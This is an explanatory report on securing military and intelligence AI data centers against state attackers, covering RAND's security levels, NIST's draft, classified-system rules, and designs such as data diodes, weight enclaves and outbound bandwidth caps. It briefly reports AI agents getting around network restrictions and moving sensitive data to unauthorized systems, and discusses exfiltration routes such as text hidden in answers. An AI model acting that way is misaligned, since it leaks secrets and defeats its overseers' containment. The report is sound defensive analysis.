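# Securing military and intelligence AI data centers against nation-state attackers

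## What these data centers hold and who would attack them

An AI data center is a building full of computers that train and run AI models. Military and intelligence services want their own, or guarded space in somebody else's, because they use AI models to work with secrets such as intelligence reports, satellite images, war plans and weapons data. A foreign intelligence service that has made a site a priority can spend years attacking it, recruit someone inside, or tamper with equipment before delivery. Most computer security aims to make a target more trouble than it is worth, which does not deter such an attacker.

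The field is young. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. A year later, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, still found a lack of established standards and best practices for securing them. Most public documents are American, and many address private AI companies. NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems (the US government's term for systems that do military, intelligence or classified work) unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. The draft also covers only the computers, not the fence, the building, the power supply, the supply chain or the staff. Military planners can still draw on it, because classified AI clouds use much the same machines as commercial ones.

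### Weights, chips and the four zones

A trained AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During training, computers process an enormous body of text, images or other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's output improves. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which computers run a user's question through the weights to produce an answer.

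Training a model costs far more than running it, which is why the weights are worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), whose vocabulary most of the field uses, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and escapes any restrictions and monitoring that the owner has put on the model's use.

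Both jobs run on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs that do the heavy arithmetic. Guo and Tomlinson describe everything around those chips using four zones that NIST first drew up for scientific supercomputers.

The computing zone holds the servers, each with several accelerators and a stack of very fast memory beside every chip. While a model is in use, its weights are stored in that memory. A large model is spread over many accelerators that must constantly exchange results over high-speed interconnects. One kind of link connects accelerators within a rack and another connects the racks, joining tens of thousands of chips in the largest systems. On many of these networks, one machine can read another's memory directly. This design is fast, but it keeps weights and data always moving over cables and through network cards, where someone might intercept them.

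The storage zone holds the raw data, the prepared training sets, the finished models and the checkpoints. Checkpoints are snapshots of a partly trained model, saved so that training can restart after a fault. Each one is also a set of weights, so an operator who wants to guard the weights has to find all the copies first.

Users and outside data enter through the access zone. People log in there, and software called an AI gateway passes their questions to the right servers and returns the answers. Separate transfer machines move large datasets in and out. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging the questions and answers as a first step toward spotting misuse. In an intelligence agency, that log is itself a valuable target because it gathers months of analysts' questions in one place. The draft rates the access zone of an AI data center as more exposed than that of a scientific supercomputer because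 it exchanges far more traffic with the outside. RAND assumed that a commercial model must be available online to customers, but a government agency can restrict access to very few people.

Administrators work from the management zone, where they schedule jobs, set up machines, handle accounts and watch for intruders. They can reach every server through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the main board. The BMC has its own network connection and works independently of the server's operating system. It can switch the power, change how the machine starts up and install new firmware, the low-level software inside the components. An attacker who controls the BMC operates at a lower level than most security software and can keep that control even after the server is completely reinstalled. Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on firmware among the most significant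 threats to an AI data center.

### Theft, spying, sabotage and denial of service

Weight theft gets most of the attention, and attackers have an extra reason to steal the weights of a military model. Models can memorize parts of their training data, and Guo and Tomlinson note that it is difficult to prove that a model has not. If an agency has trained a model further on classified reports, it is prudent to assume that anyone who copies the weights also gets some of the reports. The know-how behind a model is another target, and it is harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the study of weights, says this know-how is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on.

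An attacker can also watch how people use the model, without stealing or altering its weights. A single question may reveal which ship, official or weapon an agency is interested in, and a long run of questions reveals what the agency does not know. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a nonprofit task force, lists a model's inputs and outputs among the assets to protect because an adversary could poison the inputs or use the outputs to build an imitation of the model. Those reasons suit a private lab, but an intelligence service should probably give the secrecy of its questions a higher priority than the draft does.

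Saboteurs aim to make an AI system's answers wrong. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that this threat grows as rivals catch up, since a state with good models of its own gains less from stealing and more from holding the other side back. She was particularly worried about slow sabotage that is hard to detect. Operators may take a long time to suspect a deliberate error because they are used to accidental ones. In the largest systems, according to Guo and Tomlinson, components fail daily and sometimes hourly, and defective chips occasionally return wrong results without any error message. They also cite research in which deliberately induced memory faults in GPUs substantially lowered a model's accuracy.

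A chatbot's wrong answer can have serious consequences in military use, even when no attacker caused it. Wilkins (2026) recounts in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* that US commanders came close to sending a team to seize a Chinese cargo ship after an analyst's chatbot invented a manifest that listed nuclear weapons.

Finally, denial of service means putting the system out of action. Attackers can flood it with requests, or send requests designed to take an unusual amount of computation. They can also attack its power and cooling, or strike the building itself, for instance with drones. A training run that has been going for weeks can halt if one server fails.

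These aims conflict. A second site with a full copy of the model helps an agency withstand an attack on the first, but it also gives thieves another place to try to steal the model. Strict isolation protects secrets but slows the repairs and updates that keep the service running. An agency therefore has to decide which losses it could tolerate before it can define "secure" for a given site.

### RAND's five levels and the attackers behind them

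RAND's 2024 study gave the field a common scale. It sorts attacking operations into five classes by their resources and skill, and for each class it defines a security level that would likely stop those operations.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort |
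| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organizations with ample resources, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation in the top class as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also draw on a state's infrastructure and the access it has built up over decades. A major power could afford such an operation. According to RAND, the Pentagon's 2020 budget included at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations.

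RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security, and listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. For each attack, experts estimated how likely a single operation from each attacker class was to succeed, on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers then put each protective measure in the benchmark for the lowest security level at which the attack it counters scored above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks looked feasible only for the two classes of state operations, and defending against those eight is roughly what separates SL4 and SL5 from good commercial practice.

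The scores assume a victim with SL1 defenses, those of an average technology company, so they are not the odds of success against a guarded military site. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers but much less about states. They disagreed most about side channels, which leak secrets through physical by-products such as a machine's emissions, and about large stockpiles of zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. RAND thought the scores could plausibly be underestimates. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

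For a military user, the more serious limit is that RAND scored only the theft of weights and deliberately excluded poisoned training data, tampering and outages. A site that fully met the SL5 benchmark could still give wrong answers or go offline in a crisis. Thiergart and colleagues widen the goal to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but their draft, like RAND's report, addresses private labs, which they hope will be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

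### What a thousand experts means when software can hack

A definition by headcount made sense when skilled hackers were scarce and all human, which is no longer the case. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart pointed to a milestone from the week before, when someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Several generations of stronger models have followed o3. Guo and Tomlinson now write about fully autonomous attacks by AI agents. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, expects AI models to give increasing power to adversaries with fewer resources.

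There are fewer good measurements of the change than statements about it. The NIST draft gives one for time-to-exploit, the gap between the public disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack that uses it. It reports that the average has fallen "by more than 1,000 since 2018" but gives no unit, so the drop could be 1,000 days or a thousandfold. The figure also covers all attackers, whether or not they used AI. It supports the view that defenders have much less time to install a fix than they used to, but it does not measure how many human hackers an AI agent replaces.

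One sensible way to keep RAND's definition is to treat the 1,000 people as an amount of skilled work, whether people or AI do it. With more computing power, AI can do more searching of code for flaws, writing of software to exploit them and combing through stolen files. Recruiting a technician, intercepting a shipment of servers and planting a listening device do not yet scale this way, and neither does access that took a state decades to build. On this reading, AI moves a criminal group or a middling state up RAND's ranking of attackers for purely digital attacks but leaves it about where it was for the rest.

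Top-priority operations may also become more common. RAND described them as infrequent even for the most advanced states, but if that was because expert teams were few, easier access to expertise should make them more frequent. This is an inference that RAND's 2024 scores cannot confirm. Still, an agency that settles for SL4 because it expects no state to use its best team against the site is relying on a shortage of expert teams, which may be ending.

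Guo and Tomlinson class AI agents as potential insiders, alongside employees and contractors, because the agents act on their own with whatever access their operators grant them.

### Who runs such sites today

Some governments own and operate the machines themselves, as the US nuclear weapons laboratories have long done with their classified supercomputers. Commercial cloud providers are now entering nuclear weapons work too. In June 2026 NNSA, the agency in charge of the American nuclear stockpile, announced a cloud it had set up with Amazon Web Services (AWS) for Secret and Restricted Data, the latter being the legal category for nuclear weapons information (NNSA, 2026).

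AWS has the longest record among commercial providers. It won a $600 million contract with the CIA in 2013 and opened its first region (a cluster of data centers that customers use as one) for Secret data in 2017, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). It opened a second in 2025, when it also had two top-secret regions, according to Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025). The company plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US agencies and aims for 1.3 gigawatts of capacity.

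Since June 2026, defense contractors have been able to run their own classified work on AWS too. Amazon says the new service has a provisional authorization at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's cloud standard for information classified Secret, and that the arms maker Northrop Grumman was its first user. Stanciuc (2026), in *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*, reports that, according to the company, NATO has approved AWS for the alliance's lowest classification level after an evaluation by Spain's CCN.

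CoreWeave, which rents accelerators to leading AI labs, is at a much earlier stage. In July 2026 it announced that it would work with the contractor Leidos to offer its platform in data centers accredited as SCIFs, the US standard for rooms and buildings that handle the most sensitive intelligence (CoreWeave, 2026). The company only "plans to offer" the platform, its features are "envisioned", and deployment depends on federal funding. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan in the present tense, and its headline can easily give the impression that the site already exists. Constantin also identifies security clearance, rather than the supply of chips, as the bottleneck.

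The US Army plans to lease land on its bases to private companies for data centers. In March, the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) named the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas and the operator CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would finance, build and run the centers, with first operations in fiscal 2027 and 2029, though the deals were not yet final. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) puts the leases at 50 years. In return, The Washington Times (2026) reported, the Army gets a dedicated share of the computing power for AI-driven weapons and decision systems. In November, the Army offered 25-year leases on nine more bases. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center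 projects*, notes that the Army will reject any data center proposal that doesn't include a power plant, and that bidding closes on January 18, 2027.

Although a base has a fence and soldiers, these would be commercial data centers, and the Army might share a building with other customers. Guo and Tomlinson list the risks of sharing hardware: data leaking from one customer to another, side channels, and attacks through power and heat. The Army's March announcement mentions neither a classification level nor a security standard for the Army's share. The government can keep some control through the lease. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026), a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the government may retain ownership and inspection rights on federal land.

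### What outsiders can check

The public can confirm that a contract exists or how many acres a lease covers, but not whether a site would withstand an attack by a capable state. Planche (2026) observes in *AWS Built a Classified Cloud for Select Contractors* that press coverage of AWS's new service relied on what executives said in a press call, not on an independent audit or a published accreditation document. Keeping such documents secret is reasonable because they would help an attacker, but it means the public learns the name of the authorization without seeing any of the evidence for it.

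Impact Level 6 is a standard for handling Secret information, whereas SL5 on RAND's scale is defined by the top-level attackers a site must withstand. Thiergart and colleagues promise a detailed mapping from one to the other in a future revision of their draft. Until someone publishes one, outsiders can learn little about where a site stands on RAND's scale from knowing that it is authorized for Secret information.

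When an agency runs a model that a private lab trained, the lab usually keeps a copy of the weights outside the classified site. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among its 38 routes of attack. In May 2025 Thiergart, who works with the labs, guessed that most leading labs were between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. That personal estimate is now a year and a half old. If it was roughly right, a state that wanted such a model's weights would have tried the lab first. It would need to break into the military site only for the classified data, the versions of the model trained on that data, and the questions people ask, which exist nowhere else.

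Even elected officials have trouble finding out more. Representative Veronica Escobar, whose district includes Fort Bliss, wrote to the Secretary of the Army in May about a project there that planners had discussed at close to 2.5 gigawatts, nearly twice what AWS plans for all its government regions (Escobar, 2026). Army representatives had told her that the anti-terrorism and force protection assessments were not complete, although the site would be right beside the base's outer fence. She asked for a classified briefing.

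## Setting the security requirement

Before anyone designs a classified AI site, an official has to decide which attackers it must withstand and which rules its builders must follow. American policy is fairly clear about the attackers, but the rules come from several bodies, and some have not been written yet.

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* calls for military and intelligence data centers that are "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", because agencies will probably use AI with some of the government's most sensitive data. This is close to RAND's definition of Security Level 5 (SL5), but the plan does not mention RAND's levels and gives no test for "resistant". It is also unclear about which sites it covers. A data center full of top-secret intelligence clearly holds some of the most sensitive data, but one that handles only routine Secret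 documents may not.

In its plan, the White House asked the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST (including its AI center, CAISI) to lead the writing of new technical standards with industry. The plan sets no deadline and, as a policy document, does not bind contractors until an agency writes its requirements into a contract or rule. Three of the four lead bodies do much of their work in secret, so the public may never see what they produce. The most visible result so far has come from NIST.

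### NIST's draft and the missing half

SP 800-239, a draft that Guo and Tomlinson published on July 27, 2026, analyzes threats and offers basic recommendations. Guo and Tomlinson expect these to lead to security guidelines later, so an official cannot use the draft as a pass-or-fail checklist for a site. The draft leaves everything outside the computing environment to a "correlative initiative".

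NIST's draft does not automatically apply to military and intelligence sites, because NIST guidelines need special approval before they apply to national security systems. The draft is the first public product of a White House request for standards, which appeared under a heading about those sites.

It may still reach them indirectly. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that agencies have turned earlier NIST publications into contract terms and may do the same with this one. Officials in charge of classified systems can also choose to adopt NIST's work, as they did long ago with its main catalog of security controls.

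Comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026. Guo and Tomlinson do not appear to have published a revised version since then.

NIST has revealed little about the parallel effort. The best clue is the agenda of an online workshop it held on July 22 and 23, which lists a talk by Tomlinson of CAISI on an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework", separate from Guo's talk on the draft. This framework is probably the wider standard, though the agenda gives only its title. The workshop's page, NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, lists the Defense Department's supercomputing program as a co-organizer and includes construction, physical security and personnel among the topics. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) was due to give the opening remarks. So the military and intelligence agencies are involved, but no public draft of the framework seems to have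 appeared by early December.

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October it issued guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and other bodies on incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intent. NSA (2026) gives examples such as agents getting around network restrictions or moving sensitive data to unauthorized systems. The guidance contains ten practices for preparing for such incidents and responding to them during evaluations. NSA recommends it particularly to people who protect national security systems, but it is not binding. It is useful here because a security requirement written only for foreign attackers would not cover a leak caused by the model itself.

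### The rules that already bind classified sites

While they wait for an AI standard, officials have to use the existing rules. They first need to determine whether a system counts as a national security system. One that uses Secret reports to answer questions does, whether the agency or a contractor runs it, but an unclassified assistant for Pentagon payroll clerks does not.

Such systems fall under CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems. Officials rate each system low, moderate or high separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The three ratings determine a starting set of controls from NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security measures that civilian agencies also use. Officials then adjust the set and add overlays, which are ready-made packages of changes for a particular kind of system or information.

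ICD 503, the intelligence community's directive on information technology risk, requires that before a system goes into use, a senior official weigh the risk that remains after all the controls are in place and decide whether to accept it. The directive also pushes agencies to rely on one another's assessments where they can.

ICD 705 sets the rules for SCIFs, the facilities that hold sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence whose sources and methods need special protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, it specifies in detail the requirements for the perimeter, intrusion detection, access control, soundproofing and protection against spying through emissions. A site that holds only ordinary Secret information follows different physical security rules.

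Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for Secret data in the cloud, builds on CNSSI 1253 and FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for civilian government clouds. It is the Pentagon's highest impact level, so a cloud for Top Secret work needs authorization under other rules.

### Where an AI cluster breaks their assumptions

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank report from the Foundation for American Innovation, is the fullest public account of how AI clusters differ from the systems security standards were designed for. It compares SP 800-53 and other widely used standards with the design of a data center that trains frontier models for a single owner. Its main finding is that the standards work well for their intended environments, which did not include AI training.

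The report does not examine the four classified-system rules. However, CNSSI 1253 and Impact Level 6 take their controls from SP 800-53, so they should share most of its gaps. Extending the findings to the two intelligence directives takes more guesswork.

Many controls in SP 800-53 work best when traffic passes through a few points where a firewall or monitor can inspect it. In a training cluster, most traffic moves between accelerators inside the building. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the networks linking accelerators lack inspection points, and that ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the volume of traffic. An official applying CNSSI 1253 can therefore select a control that nobody knows how to implement on the accelerator network, which is the cluster's most important network.

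The ratings in CNSSI 1253 are also a problem because officials base them on the kinds of information a system holds, and the think tank notes that existing standards do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data. Officials would have to remember that a checkpoint contains the weights and rate its storage as highly as the model in use, even though it looks like a routine backup, for which the obvious concern is availability.

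Under ICD 503, an official judges the remaining risk, and that judgment is only as good as the evidence behind it. Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits capture a system at one moment, while an AI data center changes constantly as operators update models and move data. They want automated logging wherever a person or system accesses the data. The risk is also harder to contain because an attacker who takes over the management network, including the small controllers inside the servers, can spread across the whole cluster. An agency that dislikes a vendor's firmware has little leverage, since few companies make this hardware.

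ICD 705 is stronger than commercial practice in protecting against leaking emissions. The think tank observes that data center standards rarely include sufficient protection against them, except in classified environments. But the typical SCIF is a place where people read and discuss secrets, and a large AI hall has far more power and cooling equipment, all of which an attacker could try to reach. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 and additional overlays for AI data centers. Luis Cosio, a member of their group, was due to present such an overlay, called AI705, at NIST's July workshop.

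The main difficulty with Impact Level 6 is that commercial clouds save money by sharing hardware among customers. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if an accelerator's memory is not properly cleared after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. The think tank looked only at sites with a single owner and user, so its work does not address this risk. An official can avoid the problem by requiring dedicated accelerators, which cost more.

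As a stopgap, the think tank recommends starting from the high-impact set of controls in SP 800-53 and recording every place where an accelerator network needs a substitute control. This record would be useful even for a site that has to follow CNSSI 1253, because the accepting official could see which controls are documented but not in place.

### What Congress has required

The defense authorization act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to put in place a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover threats such as tampering with models, leaking data and extracting a model through its answers. The Secretary also had to review the department's practices and report to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026, identifying gaps and any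 extra powers or money the department needs.

US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) matters more for data centers because it covers physical security and extends to contractors. It requires a security framework for AI that the Defense Department acquires, which it explicitly defines to include model weights, source code and training data. The strictest tier must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". The Secretary must then change the department's purchasing rules, or take similar action, to require companies that develop, store or host this AI to comply.

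Section 1513 could help protect the copy of the weights that a lab usually keeps outside the classified site. A lab's own data center is normally not a national security system, so CNSSI 1253 does not apply there, but the Pentagon could use section 1513 to demand comparable protection as a condition of the contract. The section also directs the Pentagon to draw on NIST's Special Publication 800 series as far as feasible, so defense contracts could plausibly come to incorporate SP 800-239.

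Section 1513 is weak on timing because it sets no date for the framework or for the change in purchasing rules. Its only deadline, also in mid-June 2026, is for a status update to Congress. The section also requires the Secretary to weigh the costs of slowing AI development against the security benefits, which gives contractors an argument for lighter requirements. Neither section obliges the Pentagon to publish its policy, report or update, so the lack of public documents does not prove that it missed the dates. But a company designing a data center now has no public text to work from.

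The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* mentions counterfeit parts and data poisoning in its summary of section 1512, but the act lists them in section 1513, so the act itself is the better source for details.

The 2027 act was still unfinished in the fall. The House passed its version 216 to 212, Williams (2026) reported in July in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a different version 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the committee's text in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own version.

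Two House proposals could change the requirement. An early House Armed Services subcommittee draft included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The second proposal would directly affect the data centers that companies plan to build on Army bases. Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026) describes a provision by Representative Cory Mills that would bar companies leasing military land from using certain circuit boards, chips and other parts because of where they come from. The Army warned that this could endanger more than $1.3 billion of planned private investment. If the provision became law, it would be a binding security rule even for on-base buildings not used for classified work.

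### The SL5 draft and how a government could use it

None of these rules has a category for SL5. The closest thing to a written SL5 standard is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that began work in March 2025 and published version 0.1 a year later. Thiergart and colleagues describe a small core team that leads a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data center operators. The draft's acknowledgments include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of cybersecurity at NSA, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

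The task force was aiming for 2028 or 2029, so it concentrated the first version on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware purchases and new organizational skills. That emphasis is useful to governments, which also build slowly. The task force also wants labs to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to, but governments have less use for that option because a site that holds classified data needs protection from the first day.

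The SL5 draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. It specifies only what SL5 adds or changes, on the assumption that an organization already has most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. This makes it easier to combine with CNSSI 1253, which uses the same catalog. An official can compare the two control by control to see where the SL5 draft requires more.

The task force borrowed from ICD 705 for its building requirements but replaced the government elements with private ones. It substituted "SL5-protected information" for classified information, a company's chief security officer for the government's accrediting official, and its own vetting scheme for security clearances. A government site would need to reverse all three substitutions. It would also have less trouble with one of the draft's open questions, whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a state.

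The draft is also incomplete for a military user. SP 800-53 has 20 families of controls, and version 0.1 specifies changes in ten of them. Contingency planning and incident response are not among the ten, although availability is one of the draft's goals. The draft is mainly intended for a lab close to automating its own AI research, where most of a model's value comes from internal work. A command that needs a model's answers during a missile attack would have to look elsewhere for standards on staying online.

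Other standards are on the way. RAND was due to present an SL3 standard at NIST's July workshop. The standard would help with less sensitive sites but would not be enough for classified ones, which face foreign intelligence services.

### Two sites compared

Two hypothetical sites show how an official might set the security requirement. At the first, the Navy wants an assistant that uses Secret reports to answer officers' questions. It buys a finished model from a private lab and runs it in a commercial cloud. At the second, an intelligence agency wants to train a new frontier model in its own building, partly on Top Secret intelligence.

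| | Inference site for Secret data | Training site for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Main losses | Officers' questions, Secret reports, false answers, an outage in a crisis | The only copies of the weights, top-secret training data, hidden sabotage of the model |
| Attackers to plan for | SL4, or SL5 if the system supports war plans or targeting | SL5 |
| Possible CNSSI 1253 ratings | Integrity and availability high, confidentiality at least moderate | Confidentiality and integrity high, availability moderate |
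| Other binding rules | Impact Level 6 | ICD 503, and ICD 705 for the building |
| Useful but not binding | SP 800-239 on AI gateways and logging | SL5 draft, think tank's list of gaps |

The choice of SL4 for the Navy's site is debatable. The lab holds another copy of the weights, so a thief has less reason to attack this one, and most of the documents have limited value on their own. But an adversary might give top priority to reading officers' questions just before a conflict. The official can use RAND's description of the attackers, but the defenses RAND lists are meant for weights and may not protect the questions. If budgets allow, it would be safer to plan for SL5 from the start wherever a later upgrade would require rebuilding, and to accept SL4 for measures that are easy to strengthen.

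CNSSI 1253 rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, which helps because the two sites have different needs. The Navy's officers may act on an answer within minutes, so the system has to be correct and available. The training site can tolerate a shutdown better because a run can restart from a checkpoint. Its operators can therefore isolate it more strictly, even if repairs then take longer. Integrity needs a high rating at both sites. An attacker who corrupts the model during training could affect every system that later uses it.

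For the training site, the official would begin with the controls that CNSSI 1253 prescribes and add the SL5 draft's extra measures to the written requirement. The agency does not have to add them, because the draft has no legal force and the official who accepts the risk under ICD 503 could decide that the ordinary controls are enough. The requirement should therefore name the attackers and list the controls that the designers cannot implement on the accelerator network. It should cover sabotage as well as theft, since Thiergart and colleagues make the choice of measures from ICD 705 depend on which of these threats comes first.

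Suppose instead that a private lab trains the second model at its own site on unclassified data, and the agency adds its secrets afterward. The classified site looks much the same on paper, but the original weights are in a building that none of the four binding rules covers. For an intelligence agency outside the Defense Department, section 1513 would not help either, and the official would have to negotiate the lab's security as part of the purchase.

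### The British approach

Britain's public guidance combines some topics that NIST treats separately. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the National Protective Security Authority publish joint advice on data centers that covers the perimeter, data halls, staff and supply chain as well as cybersecurity. They wrote it for data centers in general, so it does not solve the problems of accelerator networks.

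The NCSC also has a Cyber Assessment Framework, under which an assessor asks whether the organization achieves outcomes such as detecting an intrusion. An American official instead selects controls from a catalog and checks that each one is in place. The British approach lets the operator of an AI cluster propose a new method where the usual control does not work. But the assessor must be able to judge whether the new method would stop a capable state, and there is little experience to go on. Civilian research may provide some. NIST's July agenda included a talk by Tom Green of the University of Bristol on applying the framework to a leading AI supercomputer.

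## Choosing an architecture that keeps model weights inside

Designers of a site that must withstand a capable state have to assume that an attacker will eventually control some machine in it, and lay out the network so that the weights stay inside even then. Two public designs attempt this, though neither is binding on government sites. RAND's is a sealed center that only runs finished models. The SL5 draft describes a larger private network where people also develop and train models.

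### RAND's sealed inference center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility built only to run a trained model at Security Level 5. Its computer system has strictly separated partitions connected by data diodes. Messages between partitions follow formally verified protocols, which means engineers have proved mathematically that the message handling obeys its rules. Every component has as few features as possible, down to the circuits.

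A data diode is a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction. A common type has a light source on the sending side and a light sensor on the receiving side. Hacked software cannot reverse the flow because the receiving side has no transmitter. But the receiver also cannot confirm that a message arrived, so the sender has to repeat messages or add error correction.

A model has to receive questions and return answers, so it needs a diode in each direction. A question would pass through the first diode into the partition that holds the model. Computers there would run it through the weights and send the answer to another partition, which would check its format and send it out through the second diode. An intruder on the users' side could submit malicious questions but could not log in to the machine with the weights and browse its files. However, an attacker who took over the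 machines behind the outgoing diode could send the weights out through it, so the site also has to limit what leaves and how much.

Agencies that move files between networks of different classification levels already use cross-domain solutions, which inspect each file before letting it through. An AI site can make this inspection easier by allowing only plain text, because complex documents have many more places to hide data. But a format check cannot detect a message hidden in a fluent paragraph.

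RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

### Starting from the losses

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a March conference presentation, shows how a designer might arrive at such a restrictive site. It applies STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a safety engineering method, to an AI data center that a state wants to attack. The results resemble the constraints in the design that RAND, where Comer works, published five months later.

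A team using STPA first lists the losses it cannot accept, such as an adversary obtaining the weights, whereas security teams often start with a list of threats and add a control against each one. After listing these losses, Comer and Young wrote down the steps the data center has to perform, drew a generic architecture, and removed every step and feature the data center did not need. They then defined how the remaining controlling parts must behave and repeated the process in more detail.

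For example, a team that starts from threats might protect a remote maintenance connection with stronger passwords and monitoring, while a team that starts from losses would ask whether the center needs remote maintenance at all. If users can tolerate an outage until a technician arrives, the team can remove the connection instead of defending it.

Comer and Young reached five design decisions. The last column gives the likely price of each.

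| Design question | Decision | What users or operators give up |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Tolerate delays and intermittent service | Guaranteed immediate answers |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Quick updates and live links to other systems |
| Design approach | Custom, special-purpose | Standard equipment and the staff who know it |
| Material flow | Restricted physical inputs | Easy delivery of spare parts |
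| Human presence | Minimal on site | Fast repairs by hand |

The slides conclude that the usual approach of adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". The reasoning is plausible, since each feature that stays in the design needs a defense that works for years. But the slides report only one exercise and no test of whether the resulting design is harder to break into. According to the slides, the method also needed subject experts and a facilitator.

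The first decision is the most awkward for a military user because RAND recommends its centers for emergency response, when people can least tolerate delays and intermittent service. In its summary, RAND promises confidentiality and integrity for the weights, algorithms and inference data but does not mention availability. A command that needs answers during an attack would have to add that requirement itself, and might meet it by building a second center.

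### The SL5 draft's weight enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues had to leave room for research, so they put the strictest rules on only part of the network. The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. Within it, weight enclaves hold the systems that directly access the protected weights, including those for training, inference and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Each enclave must fit in a single facility.

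Only approved software that the organization has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Elsewhere on the SL5 network, researchers, or AI models doing research, can run unreviewed code in confined environments. They can send requests to a model in the enclave and receive its answers, but they cannot open the weights.

The last defense is a physical limit on outbound data. Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps the number of bits that can leave per second, which slows a theft even if no one notices it. An attacker who controls every server in the enclave still has to send the weights through the same narrow connection, and larger weight files take longer to send.

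RAND's fixed software gives an attacker fewer ways in than an SL5 enclave's updatable software, but operators cannot easily change what the center does. An SL5 enclave can receive new code whenever the organization signs it, which makes the people and machines that do the signing a target. An attacker who gets malicious code signed can run it inside the enclave, and the cap then has to keep the weights from leaving.

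### The outbound cap in numbers

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The weights then amount to 8 trillion bits. The time a thief needs to copy them is that number divided by the connection's speed in bits per second, assuming the thief can use the whole connection. The table also shows the time needed if the thief first compresses the weights tenfold, and how much text the same connection could carry, counting a page as 500 words, or about 24,000 bits.

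| Outbound limit | Time to copy the weights | With tenfold compression | Pages of text per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 8 seconds | 360 billion |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | 3.6 million |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 2.5 years | 36,000 |

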